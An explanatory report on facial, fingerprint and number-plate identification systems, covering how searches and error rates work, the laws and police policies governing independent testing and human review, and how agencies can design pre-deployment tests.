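# Third-party testing and human review of automated identification systems: what they catch and what they miss

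## How automated identification works and where it goes wrong

Automated identification uses software to identify a person from a face or fingerprint, or a vehicle's owner from a number plate. Police forces run it on footage of crimes, border agencies on arriving travellers, and some shops on customers at the door. The software's mistakes can lead police to stop or detain an innocent person. Laws and policies try to limit this harm through independent testing of the software before anyone uses it and human review of each result before anyone acts on it.

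The software can do two jobs. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether two samples come from the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner, and so does an airport gate when it compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification is a one-to-many search that looks through a database for the person the sample belongs to, if that person is in it. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that police use the software for identification. Identification is harder because a single search gives the software thousands or millions of chances to pick the wrong person.

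### One search, from camera to arrest

After an assault on a bus, an officer collects the footage and picks out a frame that shows the attacker's face. This frame is the probe, the image of the unknown person that a trained operator submits for a search. The search compares the probe with a reference database of stored, named records. In England and Wales, this is the Police National Database, a library of custody photographs that forces share. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, put its size at more than 19 million photographs.

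The software then performs three operations, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) lists as detection, feature extraction and comparison. It finds the face in the frame, converts it into a template (a set of numbers that represents the features), and compares the probe's template with those in the database, giving each pair a similarity score. Human reviewers have to work from the pictures because the templates are of no use to them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the templates as opaque data in each developer's own format, ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

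A similarity score expresses how alike two samples are, on a scale that the developer chose. It is not the probability that they show the same person, so a score of 0.8 does not mean "80 per cent sure". The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a British test report on one police product, uses thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. The laboratory's report on another product, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), mostly uses thresholds from 45 to 63, and the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly. Grother and colleagues point out that a low score can come from two different faces or from a bad picture of the same face, so it does not prove that the samples show different people.

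The software sorts the records by score, from most to least similar. A threshold sets the score above which the system reports a match or a candidate, and a second setting limits how many records it returns. The result is called the candidate list. An example in the NIST report lists Pat at 3.142, Bob at 2.998, Ben at 1.602 and Zeke at 0.707. Pat and Bob have similar scores, and the scores don't establish whether either is the person being searched for.

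A human reviewer then compares the probe with each candidate and concludes that they are the same person, that they are different people, or that an image is too poor to support a decision. In the British procedure, an operator who thinks there is a match passes it to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and then decides what to do, which may mean an arrest.

The bus case used retrospective facial recognition, which runs a search on a stored image after an event. Live facial recognition performs the same steps in seconds. A camera scans passing faces, each face becomes a probe, and the reference database is a watchlist of people the police are seeking. The system shows officers only the best-scoring record, and only if it clears the threshold. The officers then compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England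 and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A few forces also use or are testing operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone app and searches for a name on the spot.

### Counting the errors

Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state an algorithm's accuracy. The software can fail in two directions. A false match links a sample to the wrong person. A missed match is a failure to return the right record although the database holds it. The two errors arise in different searches, so each needs its own rate:

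- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right record. The rest are missed matches.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone above the threshold.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.

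The table shows the expected results if an agency ran 1,000 searches for people who are in its database and 1,000 for people who are not. It uses the rates that the National Physical Laboratory reports for the software behind the Police National Database. Those rates are for mostly clear photographs and about 180,000 reference images.

| Threshold | Right record returned (of 1,000 people in the database) | Missed matches | Searches with a false match (of 1,000 people not in the database) |
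|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 99.0 per cent and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 2.7 per cent. The false match rate (FMR) is far smaller because it is a share of comparisons, not searches. A thousand searches for people who are not in a database of 180,000 images make 180 million comparisons. At an FPIR of 2.7 per cent, 27 of those searches would return a false match. If each returned only one wrong image, the FMR would be 27 in 180 million, or about one in 6.7 million. The FPIR and FMR describe the same software at the same setting, but the gap between them widens as the database grows. A buyer who reads "one in several million" in a brochure needs to know which rate it is.

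The table shows that lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 recovers eight of the ten missed matches but adds 299 searches that point to a wrong person. Raising it to 0.90 removes all the false matches but misses 71 people whom the search would have found at 0.80.

Agencies have to trade false matches against missed matches because the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap. Two images of the same person usually score higher than images of two different people, but bad light, a turned head or many years between the photographs can lower some same-person scores, and close relatives and lookalikes can score high. No threshold can separate the two groups where they overlap. Better software or better photographs can shrink the overlap, while moving the threshold only changes whether the agency gets more false matches or more missed ones.

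The agency chooses the threshold, and accuracy is not the only consideration. It may also need to limit alerts to the number its staff can review. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour. The office might choose a threshold that gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.024. If nearly all the applicants are new to the database, that means about 240 false alerts a day, or ten an hour around the clock.

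The NIST report also favours miss rates over hit rates, because hit rates, including those in sales figures, can make a large increase in misses look small. If TPIR falls from 98.5 to 97 per cent, the number of missed matches doubles.

### A search with no threshold always returns someone

Investigators often want no threshold. In the bus case, the operator may ask for the 50 most similar records, whatever their scores. This is sensible because such searches are few, someone has time to look through the results, and the right record can rank first with a score so low that a threshold would have excluded it.

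But the software fills the list whether or not the attacker is in the database. If he has never been in custody, the search still returns 50 people, all of them wrong. A list of fixed length therefore has an FPIR of 100 per cent. The investigator usually does not know whether the attacker has a record, and the presence of a top candidate is not evidence that he does. If he is not in the database, avoiding a false identification depends on the reviewer's willingness to reject the whole list.

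### Faces, fingerprints and number plates

A camera can capture a face from a distance and without the person's help, so the quality of probe images varies widely. Faces also change with age, and relatives often look alike.

Fingerprints are more stable than faces, and a search can use several at once. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* describes test sets of index fingers alone, flat prints, and all ten fingers. With ten fingers, an agency can set a very strict threshold without the steep rise in missed matches it would see with faces. A smudged partial print of one finger from a crime scene offers much less to compare.

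Number plate software reads the characters on a plate and looks for the same string on a list, so a single misread character can point to somebody else's car. Even a perfect reading identifies only the registration, and does not show who is driving or whether a thief has copied the plate onto another vehicle.

### Where an error can enter

The reference database may contain errors before any search begins. A clerk can file a photograph under another person's name, or one person under two names. Some stored images contain no face, or several, or a face printed on clothing. An entry can also stay on the list after a court withdraws a warrant or the police recover a stolen car. A correct match can then lead officers to pursue someone they have no reason to stop.

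A poor probe image mostly leads to missed matches, because blur, dim light and steep camera angles lower the match score. Sometimes the software cannot extract a template. It can also select the wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory describes cases in which a small second face in the background caused a false recognition. Operators of the product used in those cases can mark the eyes by hand and rerun the search.

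Even a sharp probe image can lead to a lookalike. Twins are the clearest case, followed by siblings, parents and children and, more weakly, people of the same national origin. Similar glasses, or hair that falls across the face in the same way, can also cause a false match. Who is harmed depends on how the system is used. In a retrospective search, a person in the database may become a suspect, while in a live deployment, officers may stop a passer-by. The National Physical Laboratory adds that a false alert can also affect the person on the watchlist, by logging them as present when they were somewhere else.

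The reviewer can then mistakenly confirm a lookalike or reject the right person. Poor images make the comparison harder for people as well as for software, so the review may be least reliable for the probe images that most need it.

Even when every comparison is correct, the conclusion can be wrong, because a match can identify someone in a picture without showing what they did there. For example, a system might correctly match a man in a video frame to a custody photograph when he was a passenger who had stood up to help.

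The remaining error happens when the alert is correct but officers on the street stop the wrong person. The system may pick out a wanted woman in a crowd, and the officer stops the woman walking beside her. A plate reader may also flag the right car when its wanted owner has lent it to a neighbour.

### What the two safeguards are for

In an independent test, a body other than the developer runs the software on images whose correct identifications it already knows, and counts the errors at stated thresholds. NIST does this in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain. In human review, a person checks the system's result before anyone acts on it, to catch errors in individual cases rather than to measure the error rate.

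| Where the error enters | Purpose of the independent test | Purpose of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale record | None, unless the test covers the agency's own records | Slight: a reviewer who compares faces cannot see a wrong name or an expired warrant |
| Poor probe | To measure the added errors, if the test includes such images | To reject images too poor to judge |
| Lookalike | To measure how often false matches occur and help the agency choose a threshold | To notice the differences and reject the candidate |
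| Reviewer's mistake | None, if the test covers only the software | To catch it through a second reviewer |
| Right match to a person who did nothing | None | None: the faces do match |
| Wrong person stopped after a right alert | None | To compare the person stopped with the record again |

The gaps in the middle column are deliberate. Grother and colleagues used police photographs in their trials to keep clerical errors to a minimum, and tell users to raise the published miss rates to allow for those that remain. The National Physical Laboratory likewise excludes the operator's judgement from its evaluation. A good test result therefore describes how the software performs on the tester's images, before an operator reviews its output.

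Neither safeguard can help the passenger who stood up on the bus. He needs an investigator who looks for corroboration, which is evidence independent of the system's result that links a person to an event. In the British procedure, the investigating officer is responsible for this. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, the officer repeats the visual comparison and considers all the available evidence.

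## What laws and policies require

Some of the most specific rules on testing and human review are not in force. Virginia's numerical accuracy requirement expired in July 2026, the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, and the most detailed American proposal has not become law. The rules in force in October 2026 mostly let the agency using the software decide the passing score, the test images and the reviewer's task.

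The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "remote biometric identification", identifying people at a distance without their active involvement. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to this technology from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for abduction victims and for suspects in serious crimes.

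The US Congress has passed no general law on facial recognition, and state laws differ. Washington State passed its law in 2020 and Maryland in 2024. Virginia banned most police agencies from using the technology in 2021 and lifted the ban a year later, according to AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022). The act that replaced the ban had an end date, and Virginia Commonwealth’s Attorneys’ Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists it among the acts expiring in 2026. Campus police are now back under the 2021 rule, which bars them from buying or deploying the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it, according to the current version of Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. The 2021 ban never covered the State Police, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away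 from being banned*, so the expiry appears to have removed their testing and review rules without putting a ban in their place.

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The New York City Police Department follows its own policy, *Facial Recognition*, dated 4 February 2026. The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (H.R. 4695), a bill introduced in the House in July 2025, would bind police across the United States if enacted.

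| Text | Test and pass mark | Human review | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Maker's own assessment or an outside body's; no numerical mark | Two people confirm separately, with a possible exemption for police and borders | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Washington | Agency tests in operational conditions; supplier gives outsiders access to test; no mark | A trained person with authority to change the decision | No section on penalties |
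| Virginia (expired July 2026) | NIST test; 98% true positives | A second examiner confirms | Criminal penalty for the operator |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agency tests before deployment; no mark | Trained operators and human oversight | Agency stops using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| H.R. 4695 (bill) | NIST benchmark and yearly independent field test; mark still to be set | Officers examine results "with care" | Courts exclude the evidence and may award damages |
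| NYPD policy | Relies on NIST evaluations; no mark | Investigator, peer reviewer and supervisor | Discipline and possible criminal penalties for misuse |

### Who tests, and on what

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the maker of a biometric system assess its own product if it has fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises. If no such standards exist, or the maker has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the product. This is normally an officially approved outside organisation, but a public supervisory authority takes the role for police, immigration and asylum systems. The notified body examines the maker's quality management and technical documents, and runs its own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy it, so a system can pass an outside assessment without an outside test. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must state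 in the instructions for use.

Washington's law requires an agency to test the software under the conditions in which the agency will use it. The supplier must provide a technical interface through which outsiders can test accuracy and look for unfair differences between groups, and has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce any material difference they find. The law does not require anyone to run these outside tests, although LexBlog summarises it as requiring agencies to conduct both operational and independent testing. If no university or laboratory tests the software, the agency can comply with the law without an independent result.

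H.R. 4695 sets stricter requirements for test data. NIST would have to test the algorithms police use, on probes of the quality they submit and against databases as large as theirs. An independent body would also test each agency's complete system every year, with its usual settings, and measure how human reviewers affect accuracy. It is the only text in the table that would require testing the software and the reviewer together. However, the bill is unclear about who sets the accuracy standard. One clause leaves it to NIST to determine whether a system is accurate enough, while another requires the Justice Department's civil rights division to set the level by rule.

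The bill's testing sections resemble two model checklists from the Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law. *Regulating Face Recognition Technology*, the checklist for Congress, calls for NIST tests on surveillance images, larger and demographically representative databases, and separate error rates for each group. It also recommends that NIST run scenario tests, which simulate a typical investigation before anyone uses the software in a real one. *Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, the checklist for states, requires operational testing at least once a year. An agency may run these tests itself if it follows a protocol written by independent experts and approved by the legislature. Both checklists call for "high accuracy" but don't propose a figure.

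British police have no statutory test to meet. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for one live system, and the Home Office has adopted it. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and allows a lower setting only with "a full rationale", while Essex Police has used 55 on a different product. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework". The government plans to legislate. A law covering several products has to limit their error rates and let each agency find the threshold that meets those limits, because a fixed threshold of 0.64 would be meaningless for the Essex product, which scores on a different scale.

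### What a 98 per cent mark leaves open

Until July 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* limited the State Police to algorithms with "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" in a NIST report. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), the purchasing directive that applied the rule to police departments, repeats the clause.

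The clause does not specify a threshold. The British figures in the previous section's table illustrate why this matters, although they come from a different laboratory. At a threshold of 0.85, the software tested found 97.4 per cent of the people who were in the database, which would have failed Virginia's standard, and returned a false match in 2 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not. At 0.70, it found 99.8 per cent and would have passed, but it returned false matches in 326 of every 1,000 such searches. A standard that counts only true positives can therefore accept a setting that produces far more false matches than one it rejects.

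It also does not specify a database size. At a threshold of 0.80, the same software returned about 27 false matches per 1,000 searches of 180,000 images. If the agency kept that threshold but searched 18 million images, a hundred times as many, and false matches grew in proportion, each search would return nearly three wrong records on average. The true positive rate could still stay above 98 per cent.

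The result also needed to come from only "one or more datasets relevant to the application". An algorithm that did well on custody photographs and badly on frames from shop cameras could qualify if an official accepted the custody photographs as relevant. The clause did not specify identification, and NIST publishes results for verification too, which is the easier task. It also did not define the "minimal performance variations" it allowed between demographic groups.

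Suppliers had to provide new NIST benchmarks every year, which gave some protection against outdated results. But software can change between benchmarks. The State Police reported in 2022 that routine maintenance updated their algorithms automatically, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST split the Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes with new names in 2023. The statute kept the old name until it expired.

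A clause that an auditor could check would read more like this, with figures that are only examples:

> Before an agency first uses the software, and after each update, a laboratory independent of the supplier must test the version, settings and threshold that the agency will use. The laboratory must search images from the agency's own cameras against a database at least as large as the agency's. At least 97 per cent of searches for people in the database must return the right record. No more than 0.5 per cent of searches for people not in the database may return anyone. The software must meet both limits for each demographic group tested.

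If the British software performed as well on the agency's images and database as it did in the laboratory, it would meet this clause at a threshold of 0.85. It would fail at 0.80 because of its false matches and at 0.90 because it missed too many people. The clause would not work for a search with no threshold, which always returns someone. For those searches, the law would have to limit how often reviewers pick the wrong person from the candidate list, so H.R. 4695's plan to test the reviewers matters.

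### Who reviews, and what the reviewer must do

Article 14(5) of the EU Act has the most exact rule on the number of reviewers: nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An investigator could check this from a log that records both names and decisions. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers the two-person rule disproportionate. If member states use this exemption widely, a police force that can arrest people will need only one reviewer, while a shop or a stadium will need two. The general duty of human oversight would still apply, including measures to keep reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer or to search less hard for evidence against it.

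The Revised Code of Washington's *Meaningful human review* (2020) requires such a review when an agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions on criminal justice, housing, jobs and health care. Counsel Stack's *Meaningful human review* (2026) reproduces the same rule in this year's code. The law defines the review as one done by one or more trained people with authority to alter the decision. Quartz objects that an agency could deny someone a loan or a home based on the software's result as long as such a person had the power to overrule it. The definition does not require the reviewer to look at the original images, record reasons or spend any particular time on the case, so a reviewer who approved every result would satisfy it.

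It is also unclear when the duty begins. Police usually describe a match as a lead, and an agency could argue that a lead is not yet a "decision" with legal effects. A federal agency could also argue that the high-impact rules don't apply because a match is not the "principal basis" for what its officers do next. By the time an officer makes a decision that the rules clearly cover, the investigation may already have centred on one person. Requiring review before anyone received a candidate's name would avoid this argument.

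The NYPD policy does place the review at that point. A trained facial recognition investigator compares the probe with each candidate, looking at features such as the ears, nose, hairline, scars and tattoos. The investigator who requested the search runs a detailed background check, other facial recognition investigators conduct a peer review, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to continue the investigation. The requesting investigator receives a report of either a possible match or a negative result. This procedure is much more definite than Washington's, but the policy doesn't specify whether the peer reviewer knows what the first investigator concluded. The background check also comes before the final approval, so a supervisor may approve a weak facial comparison because the candidate's history seems to fit.

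Virginia's act required a "secondary examiner" to confirm the initial finding and left the procedure to a State Police model policy. Under the British guide, the investigating officer makes the second comparison.

### Limits on using a match, and penalties

Most of these texts also restrict what police can do with a match that has passed review. In the United States, the restriction usually concerns probable cause, the evidence police need for an arrest or a search warrant. Under Washington's law and H.R. 4695, a match may not be the sole basis for probable cause. The EU Act similarly bars decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. These rules are easy to satisfy if any second piece of evidence, however weak, is enough. Maryland's law is stricter because the additional evidence must be independently obtained. The NYPD requires "other corroborating evidence"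 before an arrest, and a 2024 court settlement limits Detroit's police in a similar way.

Virginia barred police from making any use of the match to establish probable cause in an affidavit, the sworn statement that supports a warrant application. This was the easiest clause to check in Virginia's act, because a defence lawyer can check compliance by reading the affidavit. As a result of the rule, however, the judge who reads the affidavit may not learn that software first suggested the suspect. The Policing Project's checklists contain a similar prohibition.

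The penalties are often for something other than inaccuracy. A Virginia operator who broke the department's policy or ran an unauthorised search committed a misdemeanour, and a second violation meant dismissal. This deters officers from looking up a neighbour, but it offers no remedy to a person whom a careful operator wrongly identified. The Revised Code of Washington's *Facial Recognition* (2020) has no section heading for penalties or damages. The EU Act sets large fines, but each member state decides how far they apply to its public authorities.

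Under H.R. 4695, courts would exclude the results of an unlawful search and any evidence derived from it. They could also award the affected person damages of $50,000 per violation, or the profits from the violation if higher. An officer who relied in good faith on a court order would have a complete defence. Police would have to give an arrested person each probe, any changes they made to it, and the candidate list in rank order, so that the defence could see who else the software had suggested. A yearly audit could lead to the suspension of an agency's use of the technology. The audit would cover the rules on warrants, civil rights and record-keeping but not the accuracy tests, so someone else would have to notice if an agency skipped one.

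### Regulated use or a ban

Supporters of regulated use argue that a ban gives up real benefits to prevent errors that good procedure can catch. The NYPD says it has used facial recognition successfully since 2011 to investigate robberies, assaults and shootings, and to identify people with memory loss and the unidentified dead. It also says it has never arrested anyone solely on a facial recognition result. That is the department's own claim, and it does not rule out an arrest based on a false match plus weak supporting evidence. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell such systems, defends Virginia's act in *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). It compares a search to the analysis of crime-scene fingerprints, except that a facial match is not a positive identification and needs other evidence to confirm it. If police follow that rule, they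 lose some time on a false match but need not detain anyone because of it.

Opponents doubt that the safeguards will work. Washington's law did not require an accountability report for existing contracts until they were renewed, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, warned that agencies might rush to sign contracts before the law took effect. The firm thought this gap was probably one reason civil liberties groups asked for at least a temporary ban. A ban is also simpler to enforce, because an auditor only has to establish whether an agency used the software, not whether a review was meaningful.

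Their other objection is to how the software is used, and it would stand even if the software never made a mistake. The Congressional Research Service reports that landlords have used video footage to identify and evict public housing residents, sometimes for minor breaches of the rules. It also describes concern in Congress that immigration officers could use facial recognition to watch citizens and non-citizens, and some members introduced a bill in February 2026 to ban its use by the two main immigration enforcement agencies. Better testing would make these uses more effective. Supporters of regulation can answer this objection with limits on purpose, such as H.R. 4695's warrant requirement and its ban on tracking people through video, but not with accuracy and review requirements alone.

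Some legislators have combined the two approaches. Vermont has a near-total moratorium with an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of minors, while Oregon and New Hampshire ban facial recognition only when it is used with police body cameras. The Policing Project would start from a ban and let an elected body authorise a limited pilot. The pilot would end unless that body renewed it after reviewing the benefits and harms. Virginia's act came close to this model, setting an end date and requiring a report before then. But no police department reported any use in 2023 or 2024, although three said in a later survey that they had used the technology. The Department of Criminal Justice Services therefore had no data on accuracy or second examiners to analyse, and made no recommendations.

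## Designing a test before deployment

Most of the rules in force leave the design of the test to the agency. A police force that wants to search bus and shop footage against custody photographs can comply with a demanding test or an easy one. To get a result it can rely on, it should work through these steps in order:

1. Define the use: what images officers will submit, which database they will search, how many candidates the system will return, and what officers may do with a match.
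2. Choose a tester who has nothing to gain from a good result.
3. Choose probes and a database that resemble the real ones. The tester must know who is in each probe and whether that person is in the database.
4. Fix the threshold, or record that searches will have none.
5. Write down the pass mark.
6. Run searches for people who are in the database, which give the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and for people who are not, which give the false positive identification rate (FPIR).
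7. Report both rates, with the range in which the true rates probably lie.

An agency should set the threshold and the error rate it will accept before it runs the searches. If it has already seen the results, it can pick whichever threshold looks best or decide that the error rate it got is acceptable. If it needs test results to choose a threshold, it should check the choice on a second set of images.

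The international standard for testing these systems is ISO/IEC 19795, a series from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under its first part, ISO/IEC (2021), testers may discard an image only under criteria they set and documented beforehand, and they must report how many they discarded. Without these rules, a tester could raise the score by discarding the hardest images as "faulty".

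### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) divides tests into technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

In a technology evaluation, the tester runs the software on a stored set of images. Anyone with the same images can repeat the test, and testers can compare several products on equal terms. It is also the cheapest way to run millions of image comparisons. But it does not test the agency's cameras or staff, and its results depend on where the images came from and who is in them.

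A scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a mock-up of the place where an agency will use it. Volunteers walk past the camera or present themselves at the gate, while the tester controls the lighting and the route. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored one in 2020 to find out how face masks affected systems that verify travellers' identity, according to the Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*. Because these tests are expensive, the Policing Project proposes that one state or federal agency run them for everyone. The tests leave out anything the mock-up doesn't reproduce, such as a real crowd or an operator at the end of a long shift.

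An operational evaluation measures the system in actual use, with the real population. The tester often doesn't know the right answers. Suppose a police force searches its custody records for a man who attacked someone on a bus, and no record clears the threshold. The force can't tell whether the software missed him or he was never in custody. False matches are easier to discover, but only if someone investigates far enough to rule the candidate out.

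The Policing Project calls operational testing the only way to know real-world accuracy. Such a test can measure accuracy only if it includes some cases whose correct answers the tester already knows. For live cameras, ISO/IEC suggests that volunteers carry radio tags, which automatically record who passed and when. For retrospective searches, a tester could film volunteers on the force's own bus and shop cameras, add some of their photographs to a copy of the database, and mix the camera images into the operators' normal work.

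An agency that wants its reviewers tested has to ask for that explicitly. The Policing Project treats the reviewer as part of the system in both scenario and operational tests, but the ISO/IEC standard covers the system's scores and decisions and excludes human factors. A tester could therefore follow the standard without measuring whether an officer picks the right face from the list. The standard also excludes attempts to fool the system, such as holding up a photograph of someone else.

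According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007), the second part of the series, the large majority of tests are technology or scenario evaluations, which stop short of real use. An agency can also run a technology, a scenario and an operational evaluation in turn, using the cheap first test to eliminate weak products and the later two to examine those that remain.

### What makes a tester independent

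A buyer may have an interest in a test's result, just as a supplier does. The Home Office and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser, rather than the supplier, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software. But the software was already running on the Police National Database, and the laboratory's report describes the continued development and use of facial recognition as a "key strategic priority for policing", so a bad result would have been awkward for the buyer. An agency that commissions the test before it signs the contract is freer to accept a failure.

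Control of the test images matters at least as much as money. Under the ISO/IEC standard, developers must not have seen the images or used data from the people in them to develop or tune the system, because software can perform worse on new faces than on familiar ones. The usual solution is the one used in NIST's *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris recognition, where developers submit their software and NIST runs it on data that it keeps sequestered. The British test reused images that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate a rival product from NEC. Reuse makes the two products comparable, provided that no developer obtains the images between tests. But it also meant that a police force had supplied the images for a test of police software, so outsiders need a full description of the images to judge whether they were too easy.

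The tester should also be free to publish a failure. If the supplier or the agency can veto publication, the public will see mostly successes. The British government has published the laboratory's report in full, including the unequal error rates between demographic groups. NIST publishes results under each developer's name. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that naming a product does not mean recommending it, but suppliers still put their best rankings in press releases.

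Even an impeccable test is weak evidence of how a different version of the software will perform. The British report gives the version number, 5.5, and confirms that the Police National Database uses it. NIST's fingerprint reports give more detail. One that NIST (2026) published in February, on software from a company called Identy, lists the product names, the version and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a change to the file will almost always change the code. A buyer can compute the checksums of the files on its own servers and compare them with those in the report. If they differ, the buyer should ask the supplier what changed and whether anyone has tested the software since. A contract can require this check after every update, which would have helped the Virginia State Police, whose algorithms updated automatically.

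### NIST's one-to-many face evaluation

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation is the test that American rules and suppliers cite most often. It is a technology evaluation, in which developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on its own images. The main set in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) contained 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST (2021) added photographs from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travellers, and searches both against formal portraits.

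NIST reports two kinds of result. In "investigation" mode, the search has no threshold, and NIST counts how often the right record fails to come first. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a supplier's guide to the results, links this mode to police work, where an expert has to review every list. In "identification" mode, NIST compares the algorithms' miss rates at the same FPIR. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* gives this rate as 0.003, or three false alarms per thousand searches for people who are not in the database. Using the same FPIR makes it fair to compare products that score on different scales.

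One NIST report describes a test with enough searches to measure small error rates. The test included 331,254 searches for people who were not in the databases, which held 1.6 million and 12 million people. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.003, almost 1,000 of these searches would return a false match.

In August 2026, Idemia Public Security, a French supplier, announced that it ranked first in every category of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people, and first in searches of border photographs. The announcement, in SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026), contains no error rates. The company says that errors on the border task fell by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry, which could mean a fall from 5 per cent to 2.9 per cent or from 0.05 per cent to 0.029 per cent.

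Earlier rounds give a better idea of the level:

- In March 2025, the software that came 11th at matching webcam images to 1.6 million mugshots put the right person first in 99.93 per cent of searches for people in the database, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.
- In July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15 per cent of the people in the database at an FPIR of 0.001, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).
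- In the relaunched fingerprint evaluation, Tech5's software missed 0.1 per cent at an FPIR of 0.001 or lower, searching 1.6 million index-finger images, according to Biometric Update. NIST had not run that evaluation for 13 years.

The webcam result shows that a ranking can mean little. If 11th place scored 99.93 per cent, the ten products above it could beat it by at most 7 searches in 10,000. The choice of category matters more. In the round where NEC led half the categories, CloudWalk did best on profile views and border photographs, and SenseTime did best on webcam images. A buyer should use the results for the category closest to its own images and ignore the overall winner.

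Critics reply that none of these categories represents police work. Katie Kinsey, the Policing Project's technology counsel, told the US Commission on Civil Rights that no independent test of facial recognition as police use it in criminal investigations was publicly available (Kinsey, 2024, *Written Statement of Katie Kinsey*). She compared NIST's work to testing a racing car's engine without the car, the driver or the track. NIST's tests don't include the frames that detectives pull from shop cameras or the officers who look through the results.

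NIST's reports support Kinsey on the main point. She quotes one from February 2024 in which error rates on lower-quality images were "often in excess of 20%" even with the more accurate algorithms. In another report, on demographic differences, NIST called for measuring the operational algorithm on the operational images. The Policing Project also notes that the best algorithm made seven times as many errors on webcam-quality images as on good ones. But seven times a very small rate can still be small, as the 2025 webcam result suggests. Blurred or badly angled frames are a harder problem, and webcam portraits are a poor substitute for them in tests.

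The critics would keep the NIST test. The Policing Project would use it as a minimum standard for any product an agency buys. This seems right, since software that fails on good portraits is unlikely to do well on bad ones. A product that passes still has to be tried on the agency's own images.

### The National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test comes closer to police use in one way, because it searched real custody photographs with the software version that British forces use. But it was still a technology evaluation, and its probe images were of much higher quality than most crime footage.

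The test needed people whose identities were certain. The Metropolitan Police had recruited 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, all of whom had consented to the use of their images. They provided 3,914 usable images of four types: custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs like those an officer might take on the street, ordinary digital camera photographs, and selfies. Outside the custody-style set, lighting and expression varied, and some people wore sunglasses or hats. But every face was in focus and fully in the frame, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The photographers had retaken pictures that were blurred or showed someone with their eyes shut.

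For the database, the police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of roughly 116,000 other people, in equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. To test whether the software could find someone, the laboratory added one custody-style portrait of each volunteer to the database and searched with the remaining 3,513 images. To test for false matches, it took the volunteer's own portrait out of the comparison and searched with all 3,914 images, so any record above the threshold was certain to be wrong. This design needs fewer volunteers because each one serves both as someone who is in the database and as someone who is not.

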